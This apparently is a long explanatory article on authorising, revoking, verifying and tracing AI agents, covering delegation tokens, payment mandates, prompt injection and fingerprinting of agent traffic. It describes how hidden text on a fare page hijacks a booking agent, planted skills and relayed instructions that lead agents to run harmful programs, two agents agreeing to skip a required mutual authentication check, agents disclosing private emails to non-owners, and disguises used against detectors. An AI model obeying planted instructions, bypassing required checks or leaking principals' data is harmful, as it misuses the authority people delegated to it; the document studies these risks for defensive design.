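- If it changes "$250" to "$900", the service computes a different final code and rejects the request.
- If it deletes the last restriction, it has to supply s₁, and it can't work back to s₁ from s₂.
- If it adds a new restriction of "at most $900", it can compute a valid code for it, but the service still enforces the $250 limit.

The blog Hacking Distributed (2014) summed this up by saying that a restriction is easy to add and impossible to remove.

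Macaroons suit a single service that both issues and checks them. They work badly between companies because checking a macaroon requires the secret key, and anyone with that key can also forge one (Prakash, 2026, *AIP*). An ordinary macaroon is also a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can use it, but only within its restrictions.

### Two grants and one budget

Suppose Ana's agent sends two sub-agents to look for flights and gives each the $600 macaroon. Each buys a $600 ticket. Both codes are valid and both purchases are within the limit, but Ana has spent $1,200.

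Neither sub-agent widened its authority. The payment service checked each purchase against the limit but never added the two together, so a single agent could also have overspent by buying twice. Ana's agent could split the budget into two $300 grants, but then neither sub-agent could buy a $400 ticket, and the total would stay within the budget only if each grant worked once.

Reliably limiting the agents' total spending requires a shared record of what they have spent. The record has to handle one request at a time, because otherwise two servers could both read that $600 was left before either recorded a purchase. Macaroons were attractive because agents could narrow them without contacting anyone, but a shared record reintroduces a central point that every purchase has to go through.

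*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a system called Bounded Agents that records a session's history and budget and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee depends on the system deciding on requests one at a time and on somebody having set adequate restrictions.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

In March 2026, Prakash published the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which replaces the macaroon's shared secret with public-key signatures, so a service that checks the credential can't forge it.

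The credential is a chain of signed blocks. In Prakash's example, a person's system signs the first block, which allows searching and email, sets a budget of $5, expires after 30 minutes and permits no more than three handovers. A coordinating agent adds a block that gives a research agent access to search only, with a budget of $1. The coordinating agent signs this block with its own key and must state the purpose, "research query: climate policy trends". The research agent then sends the whole chain to a search tool, which checks every signature and confirms that no block expands the permissions granted by an earlier one. Afterwards, the research agent can add a block reporting the result and the cost, which is three cents in this example.

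Each handover carries the signature of the agent that made it, unlike the nested names in an RFC 8693 token. The final block is weaker evidence because the agent reports on its own work by default. Someone else can check the result and add a signature, but the protocol doesn't require this.

Prakash built the protocol in two programming languages and timed it on one laptop-class computer. Checking a chain with five handovers took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086 per cent of the total. These tests didn't involve separate data centres or heavy traffic, but they suggest the cryptography isn't a practical obstacle.

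The security test is less informative. Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, including forged and expired credentials. It missed agents that made too many handovers and agents that left the purpose blank, because those break AIP's own rules and an ordinary token has no field for either. Repeating an attack 100 times also adds little when the same check runs each time. The results show that the software enforces its rules, but attackers might use methods that don't break them. For example, an agent could fill in the purpose with anything.

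AIP doesn't solve the $1,200 problem. It sets a budget ceiling for each credential, but the service checking a credential doesn't track how much its holder has already spent. Prakash leaves that tracking to the software that runs the agents.

### Reserving the money first

*Provable Authority*, released in autumn 2026 by the identity company ChainIT, makes the shared record central. Blackburn and colleagues focus on companies, whose payments often need approval from particular people. In their example, a finance director named Jane lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-computing suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, but the agent can't delegate that authority further.

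When the agent proposes a payment, the system hashes the exact payer, recipient, amount and other details to produce a digest. It checks that Jane's grant is still valid and covers the payment. It then reserves the money in a ledger and issues a credential that works once, for that digest only. The component that sends the payment recomputes the digest from the actual instruction, so if anyone has changed the recipient's bank account, the digests differ and the payment stops.

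Suppose $5,000 of the month's allowance remains and the agent makes two $4,000 requests at the same moment. The ledger processes them in order, reserves $4,000 for the first, and refuses the second. If the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier, Jane and a second authorised person both have to approve that exact payment. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's limit for future payments.

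If the connection fails after the system has sent a payment instruction, the system must also check whether the payment went through before trying again. Otherwise, it could pay the supplier twice.

The approach fills the gap that macaroons and AIP leave. However, the company and its payment partners must trust whoever runs the ledger and issues the credentials, a service ChainIT would like to sell them. Blackburn and colleagues describe an architecture but report no tests of it. They are fairly frank about its limits, which include fraud by people who satisfy every approval rule and compromise of ChainIT's own keys.

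### Taking authority back

Suppose Ana cancels her agent's authority after the agent has passed some of it to others. If the credential is a macaroon, her payment service checks every request itself, so it can add the grant to a list of cancelled ones. Cancellation gets harder the less a credential depends on its issuer, because a service that can verify a chain of signatures without contacting anyone can do so without being notified that Ana has cancelled.

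According to Jones and colleagues, token exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling Ana's original token therefore leaves the seat agent's token working unless the server's operator has arranged otherwise. The OpenID white paper calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of delegation.

The simplest defence is to make credentials expire quickly. AIP's first version recommends credentials that last less than an hour and has no working system for cancelling them sooner. An agent can do a lot in an hour, so the white paper suggests also limiting the number of operations a credential permits. Somebody then has to count the operations, which again requires a shared record.

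The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an identity provider tell other services almost immediately that it has withdrawn an agent's access. This helps only if all the relevant services take part.

Blackburn and colleagues match the effort of checking to the risk. For a small payment to a familiar supplier, a service may rely on a recent enough signed statement of which grants are still valid. For a large or irreversible payment, it must ask for the grant's current status. If the company accepts statements up to ten minutes old, an agent whose grant has been cancelled can keep making small payments for that long. This seems a sensible compromise, since the company chooses how much it could lose.

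Withdrawing authority is harder when chains of authorisation branch and rejoin. Ana and her colleague Ben might both have authorised the same booking agent, through different intermediaries. If Ana withdraws her grant, Ben's should remain in force. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that treats each handover as a link in a graph and lets an agent keep its access as long as at least one independent path to it remains valid.

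### Consent fatigue

Asking the user before every action would avoid many of these problems if people read the requests. In the OpenID white paper's example, an analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget towards the most effective campaigns, and the agent may make hundreds of changes within seconds. Nobody could review a prompt for each one, and people who receive too many prompts start approving them without reading, which the white paper calls consent fatigue.

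When a request can wait for an answer, an agent can use a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent asks the authorisation server for permission, and the server contacts the user on her phone. She can read the details and decide when she has time, and the agent can do other work while it waits.

The white paper recommends letting routine actions through automatically and using CIBA for sensitive or unexpected ones. Otsuka and colleagues object that CIBA can't keep up with the rate at which autonomous agents act. That is a good argument against using it for every action, which the white paper doesn't propose. In Blackburn and colleagues' system, too, the purchasing agent pays familiar suppliers on its own but needs a person's approval for a new supplier or a changed bank account.

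Deciding what counts as routine is the difficult part. Overly cautious rules bring back the prompts, but South and colleagues warn that a critical action can go through unnoticed if the rules are too loose.

### Signed payment mandates

Some of the most concrete proposals are for payments, partly because merchants and card companies need to know who will bear the loss if a customer denies having ordered something. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the customer's instructions in signed documents called mandates.

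Suppose Ana signs an intent mandate telling her agent to buy a ticket to Oslo for less than $600. When the agent finds a suitable flight, she signs a cart mandate approving that purchase. If she has authorised the agent to buy without her, it can produce the cart mandate itself, provided the flight meets the intent mandate's conditions exactly. In a later dispute, the airline can show what Ana asked for and how the purchase matched it.

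A signature shows that a mandate is genuine, but not that it is unused. An attacker could present the same cart mandate to two of a payment company's servers at once, and each might accept it before learning that the other had. A system might also accept a genuine mandate for a transaction other than the one Ana signed it for. Both weaknesses arise when a system handles many requests at the same time. Blackburn and colleagues cite research by Lan and others that dealt with them in AP2 by checking, while the payment is running, that the mandate belongs to that transaction, and by letting each mandate work only once.

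These fixes resemble the nonces in Web Bot Auth and the one-use credentials in *Provable Authority*, and they need the same kind of shared record. They can't help if somebody has tricked the agent into choosing the wrong flight, because the mandate for that purchase would still be valid.

Other companies' proposals cover different parts of a sale. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, also lets users authorise and control what agents buy. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises the checkout, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps merchants authenticate agents. KYAPay combines verified identity and payment details in one token, so that an agent can buy from a service where its user has no account.

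### Who is writing the standards

Several organisations are working on delegation. The OpenID white paper concluded in October 2025 that existing standards work well for one agent using several tools inside one company, but not for agents that cross company boundaries or delegate to each other. Existing standards can fall short after a single step. MCP, for example, governed an agent's access to a tool, but developers had to arrange the tool's access to the service behind it themselves.

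The OpenID Foundation already maintains some of the standards needed, including Shared Signals. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extending the foundation's login standard with standard fields for an agent's identity, attestation and chain of delegation. Despite its version number, this is one engineer's proposal, not a finished standard. McGuinness's actor profile was likewise an individual draft when he submitted it to the IETF in April 2026.

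Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed a more thorough redesign called AAuth. Under AAuth, each agent has its own key and signs its requests, so a stolen token is useless without the key. This would remove the bearer-token problem, but services that already support OAuth would have to adopt another protocol.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, may be better placed to get a standard adopted. It developed passkeys, which replace passwords with a private key, usually stored on the user's phone or computer. It has announced a working group on authentication for agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Its payments group, chaired by people from Visa and Mastercard, plans to develop specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which Google and Mastercard have contributed.

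One of FIDO's aims is to let users authorise agents' actions in a way that resists phishing (tricking people into revealing their credentials). South and colleagues' framework needs a key that Ana controls without having to manage it, and a passkey could serve as one. FIDO's members also have leverage over both sides of a sale, since Google and OpenAI build agents, and Visa and Mastercard set rules for merchants. FIDO plans to certify products that follow its specifications, which are still in development.

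## Why can a correctly identified and authorised agent still do harm?

A good delegation standard would let an airline confirm that Ana's agent is genuine and that she has allowed it to buy a ticket. The airline still couldn't tell whether the agent was buying the ticket she wanted. Long before anyone built AI agents, programs were misusing authority they had been properly given.

### The confused deputy

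In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) on a machine shared by many paying customers. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing file. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

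The customer had no permission to change the billing file. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", meaning a program that somebody tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The compiler had authority from the company and instructions from the customer, and it had no way to indicate which of them it was acting for when it opened a file. Hardy proposed that the customer hand over permission for a file along with its name, so that a customer without permission for the billing file could not damage it.

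Otsuka and colleagues find the same weakness in MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Once an agent has authenticated to a server, it can use every tool there without further checks, and all the tools share the server's privileges. An attacker who can influence a harmless-looking request may be able to make the server do something much more sensitive.

Delegation tokens follow Hardy's remedy by showing whose authority an agent is using, but an agent can still use the right person's authority for the wrong purpose.

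### Prompt injection

The model inside an agent decides what to do based on text that includes its operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every page it reads. Zhou and Zhang contrast this with conventional systems, in which programmers fix the possible steps in code and keep untrusted data separate. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this mixture by placing an instruction in text that the agent will read, and the model follows it as if it came from the user or operator.

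The attacker may send the text directly to the agent or plant it in a web page, email or document for the agent to read. Planted text can be invisible to people, so the user may see nothing wrong. Attackers can also use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code that people add to their agents. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) confirmed 104 cases across eleven agents in which planted skill content did harm with the agent's own authority. In 31 of the 89 cases covered by approval settings, the attack still worked with those settings on.

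### A purchase that passes every check

Suppose Ana asks her agent for a cheap ticket from Lisbon to Oslo and sets a limit of $600. A direct flight costs $240. While comparing fares, the agent reads a page whose owner earns a commission from another airline. Hidden text on the page tells AI agents to choose that airline's $580 flight, which has two changes. The agent obeys, and the airline and payment service run their checks.

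| Check | What it confirms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Someone with the travel company's key signed the request | Pass |
| Digest and nonce | Nobody altered the request or sent it twice | Pass |
| Access token | Ana allowed this agent to buy tickets | Pass |
| Payment limit | The purchase is a flight and costs less than $600 | Pass |
| Signed mandate | The purchase meets the conditions Ana signed | Pass |

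All the results are correct. The travel company's checks on its software would pass too, because nobody has changed the software. The airline may be honest and unaware of what the page's owner did. Its records will correctly show that Ana's agent bought a ticket within her limit.

The limits were still worth having, because if the hidden text had told the agent to buy a $900 ticket or send money to a stranger, the payment service would have blocked the payment. Narrowing an agent's authority reduces what a hijacker can do with it, but a hijacker can still misuse some of the authority that any agent needs to be useful.

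The same result can occur without an attacker. The agent might misread a fare table, or a new version of its model might put more weight on a flight's departure time than on its price. Otsuka and colleagues call it a "category error" to assume that cryptographic correctness implies that an action makes sense.

### Do agents trust too readily?

Some engineers have let the models handle security procedures themselves. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues gave pairs of agents signed credentials and system prompts that listed the steps for checking each other. In one run, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed that a one-way check was enough for one of them to issue the other a new credential, even though their instructions required checks in both directions.

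This happened once in about 840 runs with four OpenAI models. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on how they built the system. More often, the models lost data they had already received, or misspelled part of a credential and so invalidated its signature. The team plans to move credential handling into ordinary software, which fits the rule in Kasselman and colleagues' draft that a model should never have access to an agent's credentials.

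Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether agents would run a harmful program. Of 18 models, 17 ran it when the instruction came directly from an attacker, 15 when it came from a planted document, and all 18 when another agent passed the instruction on. The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

Their numbers support this only weakly. They counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the program even once in up to 18 attempts, so the totals don't show how often each model obeyed. Only one model resisted the direct instruction but obeyed another agent. The second agent's only job was to carry out what the first agent told it, so it may have obeyed because of its role rather than any special trust in agents.

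*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, points the other way. It sent 24 models 696 requests, each in two versions, one from a person and one from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. In 504 of the requests, the user wanted help to gain power or to reduce someone else's. The other 192 were unrelated to power but of kinds that models tend to refuse. The models refused agents more often in every category. The odds of refusal were 2.0 to 2.2 times as high for agents when the request concerned power, and 1.4 times as high when it didn't. If a model refuses 20 per cent of people's requests, doubling the odds means it refuses about 33 per cent of agents' requests.

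The models in that experiment answered a single message, without tools and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in the middle of a job might behave differently. They also point out that their result gives agents a reason to pose as people.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) found that most models playing a trust game sent more money to humans than to other agents. Personal data may be an exception, since Martorell and colleagues cite research by El Yagoubi and others on why models leak more of it to agents than to people. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that agents acted on a request at similar rates whoever sent it.

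An agent may comply with a harmful request because the sender appears to outrank it. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one agent asked another for things it should refuse, and agents cast as the lower-status party complied more often. Some requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke, so the result may not carry over to requests that could cause serious harm.

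In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious.

These experiments suggest that agents often don't check whether a sender has any right to make a request. They are much weaker evidence that agents are especially gullible about one another.

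Checking the messages that agents send each other can help. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) describes a system that examines each message and removes any agent if more than 80 per cent of its last 20 messages look like violations. In one test, an attack that tampered with messages succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time without the system and 1.8 per cent with it. But an attacker who sent mostly honest messages could avoid removal, and would then have to get only an occasional bad message past the check on individual messages.

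### Attesting the running code

SPIRE, the software that issues credentials to companies' programs, first checks each program's properties, a step called attestation. A stronger form of attestation uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that protects its contents even from the machine's owner. The processor signs a statement of exactly which code is running inside, and an outsider can check the statement remotely.

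This would show the airline that the travel company hadn't secretly replaced its agent's software. The airline would still need someone to have examined that software, because it can't learn what unfamiliar code does from a hash.

Attestation also can't detect the hijacking of Ana's agent, because the hidden text changed what the model read and left the code the same. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the environment guarantees the integrity of the code but not of the intent behind it, so it would still run a hijacked agent. Attesting the system prompt as well wouldn't help, because the harmful instruction arrives later, with the ordinary data.

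### Proving that a particular program ran

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use such proofs in a prototype called BAID. The user first registers hashes of the agent's program and settings on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. When the agent deals with an outsider, it proves three things:

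1. The face in front of the camera matches the owner's stored template.
2. The agent's settings match the registered hash.
3. At each turn of the task, the model's reply came from the named provider's server, and the registered program processed it correctly.

Each proof also covers the one before it, so nobody can drop or reorder a step. Lin and colleagues measured the overhead on an ordinary computer with an Apple M1 chip.

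| Step | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 15.0 seconds | 14 milliseconds |
| Agent's settings | 31.4 seconds | 28 milliseconds |
| First turn | 40.1 seconds | 43 milliseconds |
| Second turn | 37.7 seconds | 74 milliseconds |
| Third turn | 38.3 seconds | 93 milliseconds |

A task with three turns therefore needs about two minutes and 42 seconds of proving, although each step takes less than 20 milliseconds to run without a proof. The airline's share of the work is tiny. The agent's share might be acceptable for a large payment, but not for a search that takes hundreds of turns. Lin and colleagues suggest high-security uses.

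Lin and colleagues say the face check prevents command injection, in which an attacker hijacks the agent to make unauthorised purchases. It should stop a stranger who picks up Ana's laptop, but it wouldn't stop the hidden text on the fare page from hijacking the agent, because the agent reads that text while working for its rightful owner. An agent that works overnight may also reach a sensitive step when nobody is there for the face check.

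In the hijacked purchase, BAID would produce a valid proof that the provider's model recommended the $580 flight and that Ana's program acted on the recommendation. The proof doesn't cover the calculations inside the model. Otsuka and colleagues describe another method, SVIP, which uses those calculations to confirm which model produced an output, but it can't show that the reasoning was uncorrupted.

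Proving how an agent will behave is much harder than proving what it ran. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers can formally verify a simple rule-based bot, meaning they can prove it always meets its specification, but current proof systems can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues see a general trade-off in which each generation of agents can do more but is harder to verify.

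### Certifying an agent's behaviour

If nobody can prove how an agent will behave, an independent laboratory could test it and sign a certificate of the results. An airline might reasonably prefer an agent that has passed these tests.

An agent can pass these tests and still fail often enough to do harm. Suppose the laboratory draws 300 test cases at random from the situations the agent will meet, and the agent passes them all. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. So the tests give good evidence only against failure rates above about 1 per cent. At that rate, an agent that makes 100,000 bookings a year would get about 1,000 wrong.

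Attackers also look for the cases in which an agent fails, and a laboratory may not have tested those. In Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro never ran the harmful program when the instruction came from a planted document, but did when another agent passed it on. A certifier who tested it only with planted documents would have judged it safe.

The agent can also change after the tests. Otsuka and colleagues consider any one-off assessment inherently incomplete, because the same model can behave differently with a new system prompt or a longer history. The laboratory could limit its certificate to one exact configuration, but then every update would require new tests.

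One proposal is to keep testing an agent while it works, using an Agent Behavioral Contract, which is a formal list of what the agent must and must not do. The list is attached to the agent's identity, and software enforces it by correcting the agent or shutting it down if it breaks a rule. This can catch an agent that starts deleting files. But the contract covers only behaviour that the software can observe, and an agent can follow every rule while pursuing the wrong goal. To stop Ana's agent from buying a bad flight, somebody would have to define in advance what makes a flight bad and write that into the contract.

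### Checking each action against the task

Other systems, several of which Zhou and Zhang survey, compare an agent's actions with what the user asked for. Task Shield checks whether each action contributes to the user's task. Conseca generates a policy for the task using only information designated as trusted, so a malicious web page can't influence the rules. DRIFT plans a sequence of tool calls with limits on their contents, but can revise the plan as it works.

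These checks can stop an agent from emailing Ana's contacts when she asked for a flight. They establish that an action is relevant to the task, but Zhou and Zhang stress that a relevant action may still be unauthorised. For example, a company's agent might send confidential records to an outside service that would help it write a report. Sending the records is relevant to the report, but the agent's permission to read them doesn't include permission to share them.

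An action can also be relevant and authorised but still unwanted. The $580 flight gets Ana to Oslo, but she asked for a cheap ticket. A stricter check might test whether the fare is cheap, which would require reliable information about other fares. If a model does this check after reading the same page, the hidden text may mislead it too.

A different approach is to track where information came from. ToolFence checks the sources of sensitive values, such as a payee's account number, before allowing a call. A rule could let web pages supply prices but never a new payee. This seems the most promising of these defences, because it doesn't depend on recognising a malicious instruction. Someone still has to decide which sources may influence which decisions, though. An agent that shops for Ana has to let web pages influence which flight it picks, and the owner of the fare page exploited that.

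The airline can't run most of these checks, because it sees only the request to buy and not the conversation or pages that led to it. It would have to rely on the travel company to run them properly.

### Should intent come before identity?

A relying party could respond by paying less attention to who a visitor is and more to what it is trying to do. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the identity systems now being built will show a website who is visiting but not whether to let them in. An unknown agent that wants to read a timetable is no threat, but a well-known one that suddenly requests a thousand refunds may be.

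Strict identity rules also exclude some trustworthy agents. Otsuka and colleagues point out that large companies can afford to manage credentials for their agents, while hobbyists and small organisations often can't. A service that rejects every agent without credentials therefore selects agents more for their owners' resources than for their trustworthiness. When companies apply such a rule to their own employees' agents, some employees move their work to unapproved systems that nobody monitors.

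The main objection is that nobody can observe intent directly. A website can ask an agent why it has come, but it can't check the answer. A ticket tout's agent could claim to be booking a family holiday, and the tout faces no penalty for lying if no known person or company is accountable for the claim. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent has to be tied to an accountable person or organisation, because agents have no legal status and the law attributes their actions to their principals. Without this link, they say, people must either confirm every step an agent takes or accept the risk of abuse. NIST also argues that agents need a strong identity foundation.

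The objection is persuasive about deliberate lies, but much less so about hijacked agents. Ana's agent would have stated truthfully that it was buying her a ticket to Oslo, and the airline already knew which company ran the agent. Knowing the company would help Ana complain afterwards, but it wouldn't have prevented the purchase.

A service can also judge the action itself. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, Loosemore (2026) recommends checking who sent a request and what the person allowed, then limiting what any request can do. The safeguards include spending caps, fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. They work even if someone has hijacked the agent, or if the agent is using Ana's own browser and the service can't tell it apart from her.

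Ana's airline could, for example, let customers cancel any purchase an agent makes for them within a day. Ana would see the receipt for the $580 flight and cancel the flight, and nobody would need to work out what the agent had intended. But the airline would need a way to send her the receipt without going through the hijacked agent.

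## Can an action be traced to an agent that does not identify itself?

An airline that lets customers cancel their agents' purchases needs to know which purchases agents made. But agents don't have to sign their requests, and an agent that works in Ana's own browser uses her network address, cookies and login. When an agent doesn't sign, the airline has to judge from the visit itself whether Ana or her agent made the purchase. If something goes wrong, investigators have to work from whatever records the companies involved kept.

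Tracing an agent can mean answering any of four questions, and they need different evidence.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an agent? | Technical details of the visit, behaviour on the page | The website |
| Which product or model was it? | The same details, compared with samples from known agents | A website that has collected samples |
| Which operator ran it? | Network addresses, accounts, credentials | The website, cloud companies and the operator |
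| Which principal was it acting for? | Logins, grants of authority, instructions | The operator, and sometimes the website |

Identifying the software behind an action doesn't always identify its operator, because many operators may run the same open-source agent. Even when the operator is known, the principal may not be, since one operator may run agents for thousands of principals.

### What a visit gives away

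In fingerprinting, a website recognises a visitor's software from a combination of small technical details. The website receives some of these before it sends the page. To set up an encrypted connection, the visitor's software first sends an unencrypted list of the encryption methods and options it supports. The list depends on the program and its version, so a simple script and a copy of Chrome usually send different ones.

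The headers on each request can also help identify an agent. They include the browser's name, the user's preferred languages and the kind of file requested, and these details are consistent in an ordinary browser. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found one agent whose headers usually named two different browsers.

Once a web page has loaded, a script on it can read properties of the visitor's computer, such as the screen size and the number of processor cores. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that ChatGPT's agent always had a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels, unlike any other tool they tested. That agent was easy to recognise anyway because it signed its requests.

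The script can also record what the visitor does and when. In Kang and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT's agent acted in quick bursts separated by long pauses, while Claude's kept up a fast, steady pace. Both typed text one character at a time, whereas an agent called Skyvern filled in forms without pressing any keys.

### How well fingerprinting works

In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues sent six AI agents, along with older automated tools, to test websites they had built. They collected 1,383 usable visits, including some they made themselves. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify each visitor as a person or a particular tool.

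Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each through a seven-page test site. They compared these visits with those of 30 volunteers and with 90 visits by three traditional crawlers. The two teams grouped their evidence differently, but both found that a visitor's network connection is much less informative than its browser or behaviour.

| Evidence | Accuracy, Fayolle and colleagues | Accuracy, Kang and colleagues |
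|---|---|---|
| Network address | 60% | Not tested separately |
| Encrypted connection setup | 45% | 77% |
| Headers | Included in browser properties | 82% |
| Browser properties | 93% | Not tested |
| Timing of requests | Not tested | 86% |
| Actions on the page | Not tested | 100% |
| All combined | 99.3% | 100% |

In Kang and colleagues' tests, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly identical connections and headers. Using connections alone or headers alone, the classifier never correctly identified Google's Gemini agent. It could separate all three agents by their actions, but this took time. After three requests, its score using all the evidence was only a little over 60 per cent.

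The perfect score may partly reflect the test site. The behavioural data included which pages a visitor had opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in every run. All the volunteers used a laptop belonging to the researchers, which protected their privacy but made their connections unusually alike. Thirty people are also too few to measure rare mistakes. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of people would still get all 30 right about three times in four.

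All of Fayolle and colleagues' human visits came from their own two machines, so their result doesn't show how often the classifier would mistake members of the public for agents either. Some of the agents ran on the same machines, which made them harder to tell apart from the human visits. They shared the person's network address and often had the same connection setup, so the browser's properties were the main evidence. Agents that ran in the cloud were easier to spot.

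Commercial defences did worse than the classifier. The agent OpenClaw got past every defence Fayolle and colleagues tried, including CAPTCHA puzzles. Claude's browser extension did too when it ran on one of the two models they tested.

### Can a website tell which model is inside?

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model behind an agent rather than the product built around it. They ran 14 models in the same harness, the software that shows a model each page and carries out its choices. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon while a script recorded its clicks, scrolling, key presses and timing.

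The classifier's F1 score combines the share of a model's visits it found with how often it was right when it named that model. Scores ranged from 45 to 96 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of task. Random guessing would score about 7 per cent.

In tests on visits made with a different harness, the classifier did little better than guessing. Training it on both harnesses brought the average score back to between 74 and 81 per cent. The classifier had learned to recognise particular combinations of model and harness, so a website's operator would need samples of each combination they wanted to identify.

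The classifier also had trouble with models it had not been trained on. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and checked whether the classifier would treat that model's visits as unfamiliar. It usually did better than chance, but often not by much. With Seed-2.0-Lite, one of the easiest models to recognise after training, it did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks. A website could therefore confidently mistake a new agent for one the classifier was trained on.

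Identifying the model can help an attacker as well as a defender. A malicious website that recognises the model can choose hidden instructions known to work on it.

### Disguise and updates

Several agents have "stealth" settings meant to make them look like ordinary browsers. Fayolle and colleagues found that these settings often made agents easier to detect by changing only some of the browser's properties, which produced combinations that rarely occur in real browsers.

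Changing an agent's timing worked better at first. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions, their classifier became much less accurate. After they retrained it on visits with these delays, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agent did than on when it acted. A website can retrain its classifier this way only if it discovers the disguise and collects labelled examples of it.

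Kang and colleagues didn't test disguises. They argue that imitating a person convincingly in every respect at once would take a lot of resources, but accept that their method would fail against an agent that managed it. Their argument seems right for casual disguises. However, none of the three teams tested its detector against an opponent who had studied it and was determined to beat it, which is the case that matters most for fraud.

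Honest agents change too. Fayolle and colleagues noticed differences in several tools within four months, and Kang and colleagues didn't check whether a classifier trained on one version would recognise the next. A website would have to keep collecting samples for as long as it used the method.

### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms if agents are rare among a website's visitors. For example, an airline's detector might catch 99 per cent of agents and wrongly flag 1 per cent of people. If agents make 100 of 10,000 visits, the detector would flag about 99 agents and 99 people, so about half of its alarms would be false.

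- Of the 100 agents, the detector flags 99.
- Of the 9,900 people, it also flags 99.

Half of the airline's 198 alarms are wrong, even though the detector is working properly. People outnumber agents 99 to 1, so a small error rate among people produces as many false alarms as a high detection rate among agents produces correct ones. For a given detector, the share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common agents are.

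| Share of visits from agents | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 30% | 98% |

The top row also applies to an airline looking for one banned agent product that accounts for one in a thousand visits, even if agents in general are common.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another test with the same error rates would also flag about 98 of the 99 agents flagged by the first test, but only one of the 99 people. The mistakes probably overlap, though, because somebody with an unusual browser or assistive software may be flagged by both tests.

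The airline should also match its response to its confidence. An alarm that is right half the time is a good enough reason to send Ana a receipt or ask her to confirm a purchase, but not to cancel her ticket.

### What an eavesdropper can learn

Traffic patterns can expose the principal as well as the agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe research by Zhang and others, published in October 2025, which showed that an eavesdropper can identify which agent application someone is using from only the size and timing of encrypted packets. This is possible because different agents call different tools in different patterns.

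The eavesdropper can then infer facts about the user. For example, someone whose traffic matches a medical assistant every evening probably has a health concern. Operators could hide these patterns by padding messages and delaying some, but this would make agents slower and use more bandwidth. Padding would also do little to hide an agent from the website it visits, because the website can see the decrypted requests.

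### What the records need to contain

Fingerprinting can't show which operator ran a common agent or which principal it was acting for. To trace a purchase back to Ana, an investigator might start with the airline's log, find the cloud company that owned the network address, learn from that company that the travel company was renting the machine, and then ask the travel company which customer the agent was serving. The trace fails if any of these companies kept no record or won't share it. Who can compel them to share it depends on the law.

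The operator's log matters most because only the operator sees the whole task. To explain one of the agent's actions, it would need to contain:

- the exact time, so that investigators can match the entry with other companies' logs
- the agent instance, as well as the key or account it used
- the model, instructions and tools it had at that moment
- the grant of authority it relied on and the principal who gave it
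- whatever prompted the action, such as a user's message, a web page or another agent
- the request it sent and the response it received

A log this detailed would contain Ana's private messages and travel plans, so the operator would have to restrict who can read it.

The operator may also have reasons to change the log after an expensive mistake. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

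hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

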